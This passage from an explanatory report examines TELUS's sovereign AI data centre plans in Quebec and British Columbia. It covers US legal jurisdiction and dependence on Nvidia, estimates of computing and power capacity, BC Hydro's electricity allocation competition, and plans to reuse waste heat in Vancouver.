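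Switching to another big Canadian telecommunications company would not necessarily help. BCE, Bell's parent company, bought the American internet provider Ziply Fiber in August 2025, and Appleton thinks the Act almost certainly applies to BCE.

#### Dependence on Nvidia

Besides the GPUs, Nvidia was to supply the networking equipment that links them and the AI Enterprise software that runs on them. The campaign blog post *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (Shannon, 2026) also points to CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing programs that run on its GPUs. Developers generally have to adapt CUDA programs to run them on another company's chips, so replacing Nvidia would mean changing a lot of software as well as hardware.

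This dependence doesn't make TELUS's claim false, because TELUS claimed Canadian ownership, operation and governance, not Canadian technology. Buying Nvidia's chips also doesn't bring a customer's data under the CLOUD Act, because Nvidia doesn't possess or control the data on a chip it has sold unless it keeps some means of access.

People sometimes confuse these two problems. iPhone in Canada's *Telus Opens First Sovereign AI Factory in Quebec* (2025) reports that when TELUS opened its Rimouski site, a journalist asked Solomon how Canada could claim sovereignty when US agencies can access American companies' servers and software. Solomon mentioned trade, Canadian data centres and possible "two-key" systems, but had no clear answer. He could have replied that the Act applies to providers that hold or control data, and that a hardware supplier normally does neither.

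The more serious risk with Nvidia is a loss of supply. If the US banned further exports to Canada, the GPUs in Kamloops would not stop working immediately, but TELUS would soon need replacement parts and security updates, and after a few years it would need newer chips to stay competitive. Canadian ownership of the data centre does not protect against this.

### The debate over sovereign compute

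ISED's argument in the AI strategy is largely that Canada depends too heavily on other countries. Canadian researchers train models on foreign platforms, companies keep sensitive data under foreign jurisdiction, and the government relies on infrastructure that Canada does not own. ISED cites an estimate that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute in Canada by 2030, and expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of it. Proposals for the sovereign projects under discussion in June totalled 850 MW by 2030, only about 15 per cent of the estimated need. Ottawa wants to create an alternative for customers who need one, and still welcomes foreign investment.

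That same month, Washington switched off an AI model in three days, according to *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026), which described the "off switch" as an investment risk for provinces betting on data centres. The danger of such a cut-off is a good argument for reducing dependence on the United States, but only a partial argument for building data centres, because a Canadian company that lost access to an American model would need another model as well as Canadian GPUs to run it on.

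Confidentiality is the other main concern. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French government data would never go to US authorities without France's approval. Appleton argues that the same is true of Canadian data, including data on the Microsoft system the Department of National Defence uses.

#### The objections

ITIF objects that "sovereignty" combines several problems that need different solutions. A hospital worried about disclosure needs control of its encryption keys, while one worried about losing service needs backups and the ability to change providers. A third aim is to help Canadian technology companies grow, which ITIF considers industrial policy rather than security. It argues that governments will pay more and may get weaker protection if they treat Canadian ownership as the solution to all three.

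It also argues that foreign legal orders are probably not the main threat. Hackers linked to China compromised at least 20 federal government networks over four years. Canadian ownership does not prevent password theft or badly configured systems, and large cloud companies can spend far more on security than a small domestic provider.

Fekete and Salloum write that the provider of a fully sovereign cloud would need to be Canadian and have no meaningful presence abroad, which would deprive it of the money and experience that come from competing globally. They suggest that building the data centres may be easier than finding sovereign products to run in them. British Columbia set strict rules on where public bodies could keep personal information, then removed the most restrictive parts in 2021 so that those bodies could use modern tools.

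Both papers stress that there are no documented cases of foreign authorities obtaining a Canadian company's content from a cloud service. ITIF bases this on public reports by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. But Fekete and Salloum acknowledge that such reports do not usually give separate figures for data stored in Canada. The absence of known cases suggests that disclosures are rare but does not rule them out.

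The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is relevant as well as the CLOUD Act. In its older white paper, the Government of Canada named that act as the primary risk to its data, because the US could use it to compel disclosure without notifying Canada. The safeguards that Fekete and Salloum describe apply to criminal investigations, so they only partly address that concern.

#### Where the two sides differ

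Appleton and ITIF agree that storing data in Canada is not enough, that customers should hold their own encryption keys, and that defence and other highly sensitive systems need stricter controls. They differ mainly on ownership. Appleton wants Canadian-controlled infrastructure for those sensitive systems, while ITIF thinks the solution even for those systems is to control access, regardless of who owns the equipment.

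ITIF's approach protects better against disclosure than against loss of service. Encryption can keep an American company from reading a hospital's stored files, but it cannot make the company continue to provide GPUs. ITIF recommends arranging backups and making it easy to switch providers. That works well if one company fails, but less well if Washington restricts all American providers at once, unless the backup is outside American control. This risk is probably the best argument for having some Canadian-owned capacity, even if it costs more.

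The American research institution Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies its dependencies at each layer and reduces those it feasibly can. Ottawa has a similar plan to build some capabilities, share others with allies and buy the rest. Solomon told the Web Summit conference in Vancouver that Canada would continue to do business with the United States (Koetsier, *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*).

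Appleton and ITIF also propose a blocking statute, a law that would restrict providers in Canada from complying with foreign orders that conflict with Canadian law. The statute would give a company a stronger argument before an American judge, but could also expose it to penalties in one country for obeying the other's law. Appleton notes that Canadian companies with American stock listings face this kind of conflict under Canada's existing blocking law, and TELUS has such a listing.

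## The TELUS sites and their computing equipment

TELUS opened its first AI factory in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025. According to BeBeez, TELUS planned to install up to 500 GPUs in a 10,000-square-foot module of its existing data centre there.

The best public description of the machine is its entry in TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The entry lists servers made by the American company HPE, with Nvidia H200 GPUs and InfiniBand, a fast type of network for connecting servers. It doesn't give the number of GPUs, but it gives a total of 70,560 "cores", which combines ordinary processor cores with similar units inside the GPUs. Each of these servers holds eight GPUs and has 1,120 cores counted this way, so the total works out to exactly 63 servers and 504 GPUs.

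### What the TOP500 ranking measures

Rimouski entered the TOP500 list in November 2025 in 78th place, with a score of 22.74 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). In June 2026 it ranked 95th with the same score, ten places above Fir, the Simon Fraser University machine (TOP500, 2026). The 78th place given earlier for Fir presumably comes from an older list. The latest list, published on 16 November 2026, has only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), so Rimouski probably now ranks between 95th and about 120th.

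The ranking uses High-Performance Linpack, a test that has a computer solve a large set of equations and counts its calculations per second (TELUS, 2025). Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Physics and weather simulations need that accuracy, but AI models can use much less precise numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits. A chip can be very good at one kind of arithmetic and mediocre at the other, so a computer's rank can badly misrepresent its AI performance. For example, the University of Florida's HiPerGator AI ranked 125th in June, 30 places below Rimouski. By the same core-counting method, it also has 504 GPUs, but they are B200s, a newer generation that is roughly twice as fast as the H200 for AI.

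Entry is also voluntary, and many owners of large AI clusters don't enter them. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (Shilov, 2026) links the shortage of new entries to AI data centres, which are taking up much of the new hardware. TELUS's claim to have Canada's fastest supercomputer therefore applies only to machines whose owners entered them.

By the standards of AI companies, 504 GPUs is a small system. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, on H100 chips, which calculate at the same speed as the H200. The same job would take all of the Rimouski site's GPUs about seven years. The site is much better suited to tuning existing models, running them, and training small ones.

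### Who uses Rimouski, and what "sold out" means

OpenText, a Canadian software company, was already a customer at the opening, according to Pounds's Nvidia blog post *Canada Goes All In on AI*. The consulting firm Accenture planned to develop products for particular industries on the system, and League, a Canadian health technology company, planned to run its AI services there. In February 2026, TELUS invited startups, university labs and research teams to apply for access, according to iPhone in Canada's *Telus opens Canada’s fastest AI supercomputer to startups and small business* (2026). Three months later, TELUS described the site as "fully sold out".

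On its product page, TELUS invites customers to "reserve GPU capacity", so "sold out" most likely means that customers have reserved every GPU. Some of those GPUs may be idle, and the building may have room for more. TELUS did not give the number of GPUs, the length of the contracts or the prices in its May release, and all three affect how strong the claim is as evidence of demand. A hundred customers on three-year contracts would be much stronger evidence than a few on short trials.

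The number of GPUs is the biggest unknown. In March 2025 a spokesperson told The Logic that the building had space for up to six more clusters after the first. If TELUS had filled all seven spaces by May 2026, it had sold about 3,500 GPUs, and the British Columbia plan was a 17-fold expansion. If it had filled only one, the expansion was about 120-fold. The unchanged TOP500 entry is slight evidence for the smaller number of GPUs, though owners do not have to update their entries when they add equipment.

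It is also unclear how exceptional the demand was. TELUS had always intended to expand to Kamloops once the initial capacity in Rimouski ran out, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Telus, Nvidia announce plans to develop ‘sovereign AI factory’ in Quebec*. Selling 500 GPUs within about eight months of opening is a good result for a new business, but TELUS had planned for it.

### The three British Columbia sites

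The May plan combined three kinds of construction. The GPU numbers in this table are estimates made by dividing BetaKit's power figures by 2.5 kilowatts, the plan's average per GPU.

| Site | Type of project | Planned opening | Power at full size | GPUs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamloops | Expansion of an existing TELUS data centre | Later in 2026 | Up to 25 MW | 10,000 |
| M3 | Conversion of an office building | End of 2026, growing through 2028 | 26 MW | 10,400 |
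| 150 West Georgia | New building | 2029 | Up to 100 MW | 40,000 |

TELUS did not give a floor area for the Kamloops expansion, and it now plans 20 MW there instead of 25.

M3 dates from 1977 and for years housed much of the headquarters of Hootsuite, a social media software company. Daily Hive reports that the planned data centre would occupy 77,000 square feet, covering all the office floors and two levels of underground parking, with a restaurant at street level. Other reports put M3 at 100,000 square feet. The larger number may include parts of the building that the data centre would not use, but nobody seems to have explained the difference.

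The difference between the two floor areas matters little for the computing. At 26 MW, the smaller area means about 340 watts per square foot, like running a household space heater on every four or five square feet, and the larger means a heater on every six. Both are far more than an office uses. A full rack of Nvidia's current equipment also weighs about 1.4 tonnes, which is a lot for a floor designed for desks, so Westbank would have to rebuild much of the interior.

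150 West Georgia was to provide two-thirds of the capacity. Westbank's concept is a ten-storey building directly above a working steam plant that heats more than 200 downtown buildings, according to Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre* (2026). The builders would also have to expand and upgrade the plant. The data centre's floor area does not appear to be public.

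### How the GPUs work together

TELUS named two Nvidia systems for these sites, Grace Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Grace Blackwell combines a Grace processor with Blackwell GPUs. In its usual design, 72 GPUs share one rack, a metal cabinet about the size of a wardrobe. NVLink connections join all 72 so closely that software can treat them almost as one very large GPU. In Rimouski's older servers, NVLink joins only eight GPUs.

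TELUS planned to connect the racks with Nvidia's InfiniBand and its Spectrum-X version of Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks. Both are much slower than NVLink, over which a Blackwell GPU can exchange about 1.8 terabytes per second with the others in its rack, roughly 18 times what a 400-gigabit InfiniBand link can carry.

To see why training needs such fast links, suppose a company in Rimouski trains a model with 30 billion internal numbers:

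1. Each server holds a full copy of the model and works on a different batch of text for a few seconds.
2. Each server calculates how every number in the model should change. At 16 bits each, these corrections take up 60 gigabytes.
3. The servers average their corrections. With the work spread over the eight GPUs in each server, every GPU sends about 15 gigabytes.
4. All the copies apply the average, and only then can the next step begin.

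A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the exchange in step 3 takes about 0.3 seconds if every GPU has its own link. Over a 10-gigabit office network it would take 12 seconds, and the GPUs would be idle most of the time. When a model is too big for one server, the GPUs also have to pass partial results to each other many times within each step, which is the main reason to connect 72 of them with NVLink.

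Running the finished model is easier than training it. The 60 gigabytes fit in the memory of a single H200, which holds 141 gigabytes, and ten copies can answer ten users without exchanging data. The largest models need many GPUs with fast links for each copy, but the copies are independent of each other, so an operator can put them in different buildings or cities.

For training, the three sites that TELUS called a "cluster" would have worked more like three separate computers. Kamloops is a few hours' drive from Vancouver, and training a model across several sites requires very expensive connections and specialized software, though some large AI companies have done it. A customer with a big training job would probably have had to fit it into one building, so the practical limit before 2029 was around 10,000 GPUs.

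The density of the racks is also why they need liquid cooling. A Grace Blackwell rack gives off as much heat as about 80 space heaters, more than fans can readily remove from such a small space. Pumps circulate coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips, and a heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the room.

### Does the power budget add up?

The average of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU comes from TELUS's figures. Galea and Castaldo gave slightly higher totals of 163 MW and about 63,000 chips, or about 2.6 kilowatts per GPU. They attributed these totals to the two Vancouver sites, but BetaKit lists only 126 MW for those two, so the totals most likely cover all three sites.

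The table compares the plan with other systems. The Fir and HPE figures are measurements published by TOP500, divided by GPU counts derived from core totals. Manufacturers put a full Grace Blackwell rack at about 120 to 130 kilowatts. The Vera Rubin range is less certain because it is based on analysts' prelaunch estimates of 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack.

| System | What the figure covers | Kilowatts per GPU |
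|---|---|---|
| Fir (H100 GPUs) | Computers during the Linpack test | 0.74 |
| HPE's own system (same servers and GPUs as Rimouski) | Computers during the Linpack test | 0.84 |
| Grace Blackwell, 72-GPU rack | One full rack | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| TELUS plan | Whole sites, including cooling | 2.5 |
| Vera Rubin, 72-GPU rack | One full rack | 2.6 to 3.2 |

TELUS has not published Rimouski's power draw, but it can be estimated from the HPE system. TOP500 records 53.94 kilowatts for that system's 64 GPUs. At the same power per GPU, Rimouski's 504 GPUs would draw about 0.42 megawatts, or perhaps half a megawatt with cooling. The British Columbia plan was therefore about 300 times as large in power, a much bigger increase than in the number of GPUs.

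An allowance of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU is more than enough for Grace Blackwell. Sixty thousand GPUs would fill about 830 racks and draw a little over 100 MW. That leaves more than 40 of the planned 150 MW for cooling, storage, networks and electrical losses, which is more than a liquid-cooled site should need. The allowance looks too low for Vera Rubin, because the racks alone would need at least 158 MW on the analysts' estimates.

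TELUS named both systems, and a mixture of the two would roughly match the planned number of GPUs and megawatts. But the largest site was not due to open until 2029, and TELUS was unlikely to fill it with Blackwell chips that were already several years old. The GPU count is therefore less certain than the power capacity. Newer generations of GPU have tended to draw more power, so TELUS would probably have ended up with fewer than 60,000 GPUs, each of them faster.

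### The plan beside other data centres

In its May release, TELUS called the project "one of the world’s most powerful and sustainable AI infrastructure clusters", but the power figures don't support "most powerful". The facility would have been large by the standards of research computing, where LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the TOP500, draws about 42 MW. Commercial AI data centres are much bigger. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, more than three times what TELUS planned for 2032, although many were older and slower models. The campus that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene, Texas, had a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts as of March 2025, eight times what TELUS planned.

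Bell has bigger plans in Canada. In May 2025 it announced that it would develop up to 500 MW of AI data centres at six sites in British Columbia, beginning with a small one in Kamloops. Its Saskatchewan plan would cost $50 billion, but only 300 MW of it predates the September memorandum. The rest still needs customers, power and approvals (Friesen, 2026, *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*), so it is no more certain than the TELUS plan was in May.

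The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power already installed worldwide equals that of more than 15 million H100 GPUs, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November ranking. If each of TELUS's 60,000 GPUs did the work of two or three H100s, the whole plan would equal about 1 per cent of that. Its share by 2032 would be much smaller, because the computing power added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

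TELUS was building to serve Canadian customers and could not have competed with the leading AI companies on size. The plan could still be useful, because a Canadian hospital or bank that wants a few hundred GPUs under Canadian control doesn't need the largest data centre in the world.

### Does AI need computing power inside the city?

Mayor Sim argued for building downtown to keep latency low, but running the GPUs in Kamloops instead adds only about four milliseconds to a round trip by fibre, plus a little for network equipment. A chatbot typically takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, nearly all of it computing time, so moving the GPUs downtown would shorten that wait by about 1 per cent.

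Spoken conversation is more sensitive to delay, because people usually reply to each other within about 200 milliseconds and notice longer gaps. Four milliseconds is still a small part of those 200. Delays accumulate when AI agents carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, but 200 calls in a row would add less than a second to a job that might take many minutes.

Uses that need replies within a few milliseconds, such as controlling a fast-moving robot or placing automated trades on a stock exchange, are poor reasons to build 126 MW of data centre capacity in Vancouver. A robot or a self-driving car needs to keep working when its connection fails, so engineers put the most urgent computing in the machine itself. Traders put their computers next to the exchange. Large-scale training, which TELUS listed among the cluster's main purposes, has no user waiting for replies.

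TELUS's own marketing also weakens the argument. TELUS already advertises "ultra-low latency" access over its fibre network to the AI factory in Rimouski, across the continent from Vancouver, on its product page. The Rimouski site sold out even though a round trip between the two cities must take at least 40 milliseconds.

TELUS also claimed that the project would make Vancouver a low-latency "digital gateway" to Asia. Tokyo is about 7,500 kilometres away, so a round trip by fibre takes at least 75 milliseconds from anywhere in Vancouver. Serving Tokyo from Kamloops would add about 5 per cent to that time. A better reason to build in the city was that both Vancouver sites were close to networks of pipes that could distribute their heat, which, unlike data, is expensive to move over long distances.

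## Electricity for the British Columbia sites

All three sites needed power from BC Hydro, which serves 95 per cent of the province's population. Data centres that generate their own electricity usually burn natural gas, which is hardly practical beside a stadium or in a residential neighbourhood. TELUS needed about 150 MW for the full plan and said in May that it had secured 85 MW.

### How a large customer gets connected

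BC Hydro connects its biggest customers to the transmission system, the high-voltage lines that carry power across the province. Others connect to the distribution system, the local network that serves city streets. BC Hydro's *2026 Call for Demand* (2026), a set of slides for data centre developers, outlines both routes. A transmission customer goes through roughly four steps:

1. The customer tells BC Hydro where it wants power and how much, and BC Hydro does an early review.
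2. In a system impact study, BC Hydro works out how the new load would affect the transmission system and what it would have to change to keep the system reliable.
3. The two sides sign a facilities study agreement, and BC Hydro works out what it must build to connect the site.
4. They settle the terms of supply, and crews build the connection.

For connections to the distribution system, BC Hydro does a planning study, and the customer then pays a deposit towards the cost of designing local upgrades.

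The price comes from a tariff, a public schedule of rates that the British Columbia Utilities Commission regulates. Large customers pay an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour and a demand charge based on their highest power draw. A data centre draws nearly the same power at all hours, so it gets more electricity for the same demand charge than an office, which uses less at night.

Utilities generally make a large customer pay for the line and transformers that only it will use. The cost of shared grid upgrades is harder to assign because other customers may benefit. BC Hydro's *Request for Applications* (2026), which sets out the full rules for data centre developers, says that applicants agree to bear their own costs in the connection process and warns that BC Hydro's early estimates may rise. BC Hydro also told developers that they could offset the cost of strengthening the grid by offering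 a higher price for electricity. This implies that BC Hydro expected to pay for some of the work itself and recover the money through the developers' bills.

### How the province rations power

BC Hydro normally has an obligation to serve any customer who meets its conditions. In November 2025 the province passed Bill 31, which allows the cabinet to make exceptions for data centres and plants that produce hydrogen for export. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) justifies the exceptions by saying that these industries want a lot of power quickly and bring limited benefits compared with electrifying mines, oil and gas operations or liquefied natural gas plants. Those older industries keep the ordinary process, although an electrified gas plant can also need hundreds of megawatts.

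The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026) allows BC Hydro to offer up to 300 MW of new capacity to AI data centres and 100 MW to conventional ones over the two years from 1 February 2026. In the third year the limits are 150 MW and 50 MW. AI projects can also use any capacity that conventional data centres do not take. A data centre counts as an AI data centre if at least 10 per cent of its electricity goes to AI, so all the TELUS sites would qualify.

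New requests for 10 MW or more have to go through a competition, and no request can exceed 145 MW. Developers can't avoid the competition by splitting a project into small phases, because BC Hydro counts the total. They also can't avoid it by going through a local utility that resells BC Hydro's power, because the regulation bars BC Hydro from supplying such utilities with extra capacity for data centres.

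#### The competition

Applications closed on 9 March 2026. Each applicant had to provide a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) for $25,000 per megawatt, or $2.5 million for a 100 MW project. A winner that withdraws forfeits that amount. Applicants also had to offer to pay at least 10 per cent more than the standard rate for electricity.

Finally, they had to agree to use less power when BC Hydro asks. The minimum is a 10 per cent cut for 144 hours a year, without compensation. For a 100 MW data centre running at full power, this is less than 0.2 per cent of its annual electricity, but it frees 10 MW for BC Hydro when the grid is under the most strain. An operator could make the cut by pausing a few training jobs, which can resume from saved progress.

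BC Hydro scores the projects on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What BC Hydro considers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 30% | Cost of supply and grid upgrades, the price offered, and how far the applicant will cut its load |
| Data sovereignty | 30% | Where the applicant is incorporated, foreign control and access, and the share of the facility set aside for sovereign use |
| Economic and community benefits | 20% | Jobs, training, and use of old industrial sites in regions that have lost industry |
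| First Nations benefits | 10% | Ownership, jobs, contracts and letters of support |
| Environmental benefits | 10% | Efficient use of power and water, and readiness to recover heat |

Sovereignty has as much weight as cost, which favours a Canadian company like TELUS over an American cloud provider. The sovereignty criterion concerns control of the company and the data, so TELUS's dependence on Nvidia chips should not have counted heavily against it. A downtown site is better for heat recovery, but that is only one part of a criterion worth 10 per cent.

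Winning the call does not guarantee a project any power. BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) explains that a winner only gets to continue through the connection process, where BC Hydro checks whether the regional grid has enough capacity. BC Hydro also would not grant part of a request, so a 50 MW project would get either the full 50 MW or nothing.

BC Hydro aimed to notify applicants in mid-September 2026, according to its web page *Emerging industries connections*. It does not appear to have published the results by early December. It may release the names of applicants and winners, but it told developers that individual bids would stay private.

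#### Look West and policy since May

Look West, which Ravi Kahlon cited in TELUS's release, is the province's strategy for jobs and economic growth. In its January press release on the competition, the Government of British Columbia (2026) described AI and quantum computing as priority sectors under the strategy, with a ten-year goal of doubling technology employment to 400,000 jobs. The strategy does not give any company electricity. Kahlon used it in January to explain both the new competition and the decision to let well-advanced projects skip it, so his mention of Look West in May is weak evidence of how TELUS got its power.

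The limits had not changed by July, when the law firm BLG summarized them in *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026). They became an issue in the October provincial election. The BC Greens wanted to block new data centres until the rules were tougher, and their leader, Emily Lowan, argued that the governing New Democrats' campaign policies did not go far enough, according to The Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say whether AI data centres* (2026). The cabinet set the limits by regulation, so it can change them without a vote in the legislature.

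### Where the 85 MW came from

TELUS did not explain in its release how it had secured the 85 MW or how much each site would get. It almost certainly did not win the power in the competition, because on 11 May BC Hydro did not plan to choose winners for another four months. The deadline for shortlisted applicants to request feasibility studies had passed only a week earlier.

The most likely explanation is an exemption that let a project continue under the old process if the customer had signed a facilities study agreement, or paid a design deposit, before 1 February 2026. BC Hydro confirmed that some projects qualified but would not identify them. In February, it declined to comment on particular projects when asked whether it would treat the TELUS and Bell projects separately from the competition.

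The existing Kamloops data centre already had some power, which could also have supplied part of the 85 MW. TELUS or Westbank could also have requested less than 10 MW at a site without competing, but three requests of that size would total less than 30 MW, so they cannot account for most of the 85 MW.

If the projects were exempt, "secured" may be too strong a word, because the exemption protects a project's place in the old process, which a company can have without a final supply agreement. TELUS may have had firmer commitments from BC Hydro, but its release does not make this clear.

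An exemption could also have saved TELUS money, because the 10 per cent premium and the mandatory cuts apply to projects in the competition. TELUS could have paid the standard rate while later competitors paid more. Exempt projects are in addition to the 400 MW that the province advertised, and BC Hydro told applicants that none of that amount was already taken.

#### From 85 MW to 150 MW

The 85 MW would have covered Kamloops (25 MW) and M3 (26 MW), leaving 34 MW for the first part of 150 West Georgia. TELUS may have divided the power differently, but the full plan was still about 66 MW short. Most of the shortfall was probably at West Georgia, the last site due to open.

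One way to close the gap was to win 66 MW in the 2026 competition, which would have been 22 per cent of the AI allocation. It is unclear whether TELUS or Westbank applied. BC Hydro expects to hold the next competition in early 2028, when 66 MW would be 44 per cent of that year's smaller AI allocation. After a win, the site would still need grid studies and probably new equipment. All of this could be finished by 2032, but a loss in 2028 would leave little time to try again, and the province has not set any allocations beyond early 2029.

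#### After TELUS left Vancouver

Kamloops is currently planned to use 20 MW, less than a quarter of the 85 MW. TELUS can't simply move the rest there, because BC Hydro approves power for a particular site after studying the local grid. Adding 10 MW or more at Kamloops would normally mean entering a competition.

The future of the Vancouver share depends largely on whether Westbank or TELUS made the agreements with BC Hydro. Westbank can probably continue with a new partner if it made them itself, but it would need BC Hydro to accept a new customer if TELUS did. The regulation helps Westbank at 150 West Georgia, since the exemption for a new facility depends on the stage the project had reached, not on who is behind it. M3 is less straightforward because BC Hydro already supplies the building, and the exemption for extra power at an existing facility depends on what the existing customer had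 signed or paid by 1 February.

### How much electricity the plan would use

A data centre that draws 150 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. Actual use would probably be somewhat lower, since data centres rarely run at their full rated power. At an average of 80 per cent of that power, it would be about 1.05 TWh.

The table compares the plan with other amounts. The three data centre figures assume full power all year.

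| | TWh per year |
|---|---|
| Kamloops at 20 MW | 0.18 |
| Full TELUS plan at 150 MW | 1.3 |
| All 400 MW in the province's first allocation | 3.5 |
| Wind projects that BC Hydro chose in May 2026 | 3.5 |
| Site C, the province's newest large dam | 5.1 |
| BC Hydro's total supply | about 62 |

The full TELUS plan would have used about 2 per cent of British Columbia's electricity supply, or as much as 130,000 homes use. Kamloops alone will use about 0.3 per cent. These percentages are estimates based on a Sustainable Business News article. *B.C. wind power deals a step to meeting future energy demands* reported that an earlier group of wind projects, producing almost 5 TWh a year, would add 8 per cent to the province's supply.

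Data centres using the full 400 MW allocation day and night would consume nearly 70 per cent of the electricity the Site C dam generates in a year. Adrian Dix, the energy minister, called the allocation roughly 35 per cent of the dam's output, according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026). His figure is correct for peak power, since Site C can produce about 1,100 MW, but the dam averages a little over half that because there isn't enough water to run it at full power all year. The TELUS plan alone would use about a quarter of the dam's annual generation, and its demand would equal 13 per cent of the dam's peak power.

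#### Where new supply would come from

BC Hydro expects demand in the province to grow by at least 15 per cent by 2030, according to a Canadian Press story in CFJC Today. Two days after the TELUS announcement, the utility released the results of its latest competition for new generation. CanREA's *British Columbia accelerates clean electricity growth with latest BC Hydro call* (2026), a statement from the renewable energy industry's association, put the new supply at about 3.5 TWh a year. The full 400 MW of data centres could use all of it. The Government of British Columbia (2026) expects the four wind farms selected to start up between 2032 and October 2033, too late for most of the TELUS plan's growth.

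In June, Dix also announced upgrades to several dams that would raise the province's power supply by 7 per cent. The largest is a sixth generating unit at the Revelstoke Dam, which should add 500 MW by 2032, according to *B.C. Energy Minister Dix announces upgrades to multiple hydro dams* (Depner, 2026). An extra turbine is very useful on a cold evening when demand peaks, but less useful for a customer that needs power all year, because it doesn't add water to the reservoir.

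### The effect on household bills

According to Global News, Dix said the province was responding to rising electricity rates in some US states, which some experts attribute partly to data centres. Charlotte Mitha, BC Hydro's chief executive, warned that serving every request as it arrived could affect affordability and reliability for existing customers.

A new data centre can raise or lower electricity rates. If BC Hydro has spare power and room on its lines, the data centre helps pay for existing dams and wires, and other customers' share falls. If BC Hydro has to buy more power, the new supply may cost more than the data centre pays for it, and other customers cover the difference. Growing demand and the recent wind contracts suggest that the second case is more likely in British Columbia.

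If new electricity cost BC Hydro 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and the standard industrial rate brought in 7 cents, both invented prices, BC Hydro would lose about $26 million a year by supplying 1.3 TWh. Spreading that loss across all other electricity use would add about $4 a year to the bill of a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. If the data centres paid a 10 per cent premium, the household would pay less than $3 extra. If data centres took all 400 MW at the premium price, it would pay about $8 extra. These amounts exclude grid upgrades, which could be expensive in a dense city.

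On these assumptions, the TELUS plan would have had little effect on a household's bill. The province has a stronger case for limiting total data centre demand, because Bell alone has announced plans for up to 500 MW in British Columbia, more than the first allocation.

BLG argues that the limits will probably constrain the industry's growth. The firm has some knowledge of the process, since BC Hydro names it as an adviser on the competition. BLG contrasts British Columbia with Alberta, which set an interim limit of 1,200 MW for large new loads until 2028. But two projects took all 1,200 MW in Alberta, leaving nothing for other applicants, which supports the case for rationing as well as the case for a higher cap.

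Other governments have also become more cautious. In August, *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (Friesen, 2026) reported that Ontario had joined British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec in setting its own rules on grid access and power costs. The federal principles of September call on data centres to protect ratepayers, according to *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development* (Kervin, 2026). In July, *Welcome or Not?* (Watson, 2026) found that residents, including some in Kamloops, had been raising questions as well.

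## Cooling, heat reuse and water

Nearly all the electricity that a GPU uses turns into heat, so a 26 MW data centre gives off about 26 MW of heat day and night. TELUS and Westbank wanted to put this heat into the pipes that already warm many Vancouver buildings. According to TELUS, the two city sites would heat the equivalent of 150,000 homes and use 80 per cent less energy for cooling and 90 per cent less water than "traditional data centres".

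The heat plan now depends on Westbank and its new partner. Phan Nay (2026) reported in *Got Questions About AI Data Centres in Vancouver?* that TELUS gave no information about the heat from Kamloops, the only site it has kept.

### From the chip to the radiator

At M3, the heat would travel roughly like this:

1. Coolant leaves the chips at perhaps 50°C, and a heat exchanger passes its heat to a separate water loop. TELUS planned this "direct-to-chip" cooling for its British Columbia sites, according to iNFOnews.
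2. A heat pump raises the temperature. Like a refrigerator, it uses electricity to move heat from a cooler place to a warmer one.
3. Underground pipes carry hot water to nearby buildings, where another heat exchanger warms the water for radiators and taps. The cooled water flows back for reheating.
4. Rooftop coolers release any heat that the network cannot take.

The heat pump is necessary because server heat is "low-grade", meaning below 100°C. Corporate Knights (2026) explains that such heat is too mild to generate electricity but works well for showers and warm rooms once a heat pump has raised its temperature. The pump needs less electricity when the temperature rise is smaller. Liquid cooling reduces that rise because the coolant leaves the chips hotter than the air from an air-cooled server room. The International District Energy Association's *Data Centers & District Energy* predicts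 that data centres' waste heat will keep getting hotter and easier to reuse.

### M3 and the city's hot-water network

The city-owned False Creek Neighbourhood Energy Utility heats 47 buildings that house more than 10,000 residents. Hot-water networks like this one typically supply water at about 65°C in mild weather and up to about 95°C in the coldest weather.

The utility's main heat source is sewage. In 2025 it added two 3.3 MW heat pumps. The City of Vancouver's *City completes energy centre expansion delivering low carbon heating to more homes* (2025) reports that they deliver more than three units of heat per unit of electricity. Server coolant is much warmer than sewage, so heat pumps at M3 could probably deliver about five. They would still be expensive. The city's 6.6 MW expansion cost about $20 million, although that included screening equipment that a data centre wouldn't need.

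M3 would produce far more heat than the network can use. At 26 MW, it would give off about 228,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, and Phan Nay reports that the utility generated only 63,000 MWh last year. Sewage supplied 41,000 MWh of that. If M3 had supplied the remaining 22,000 MWh, the network would have used about a tenth of M3's heat.

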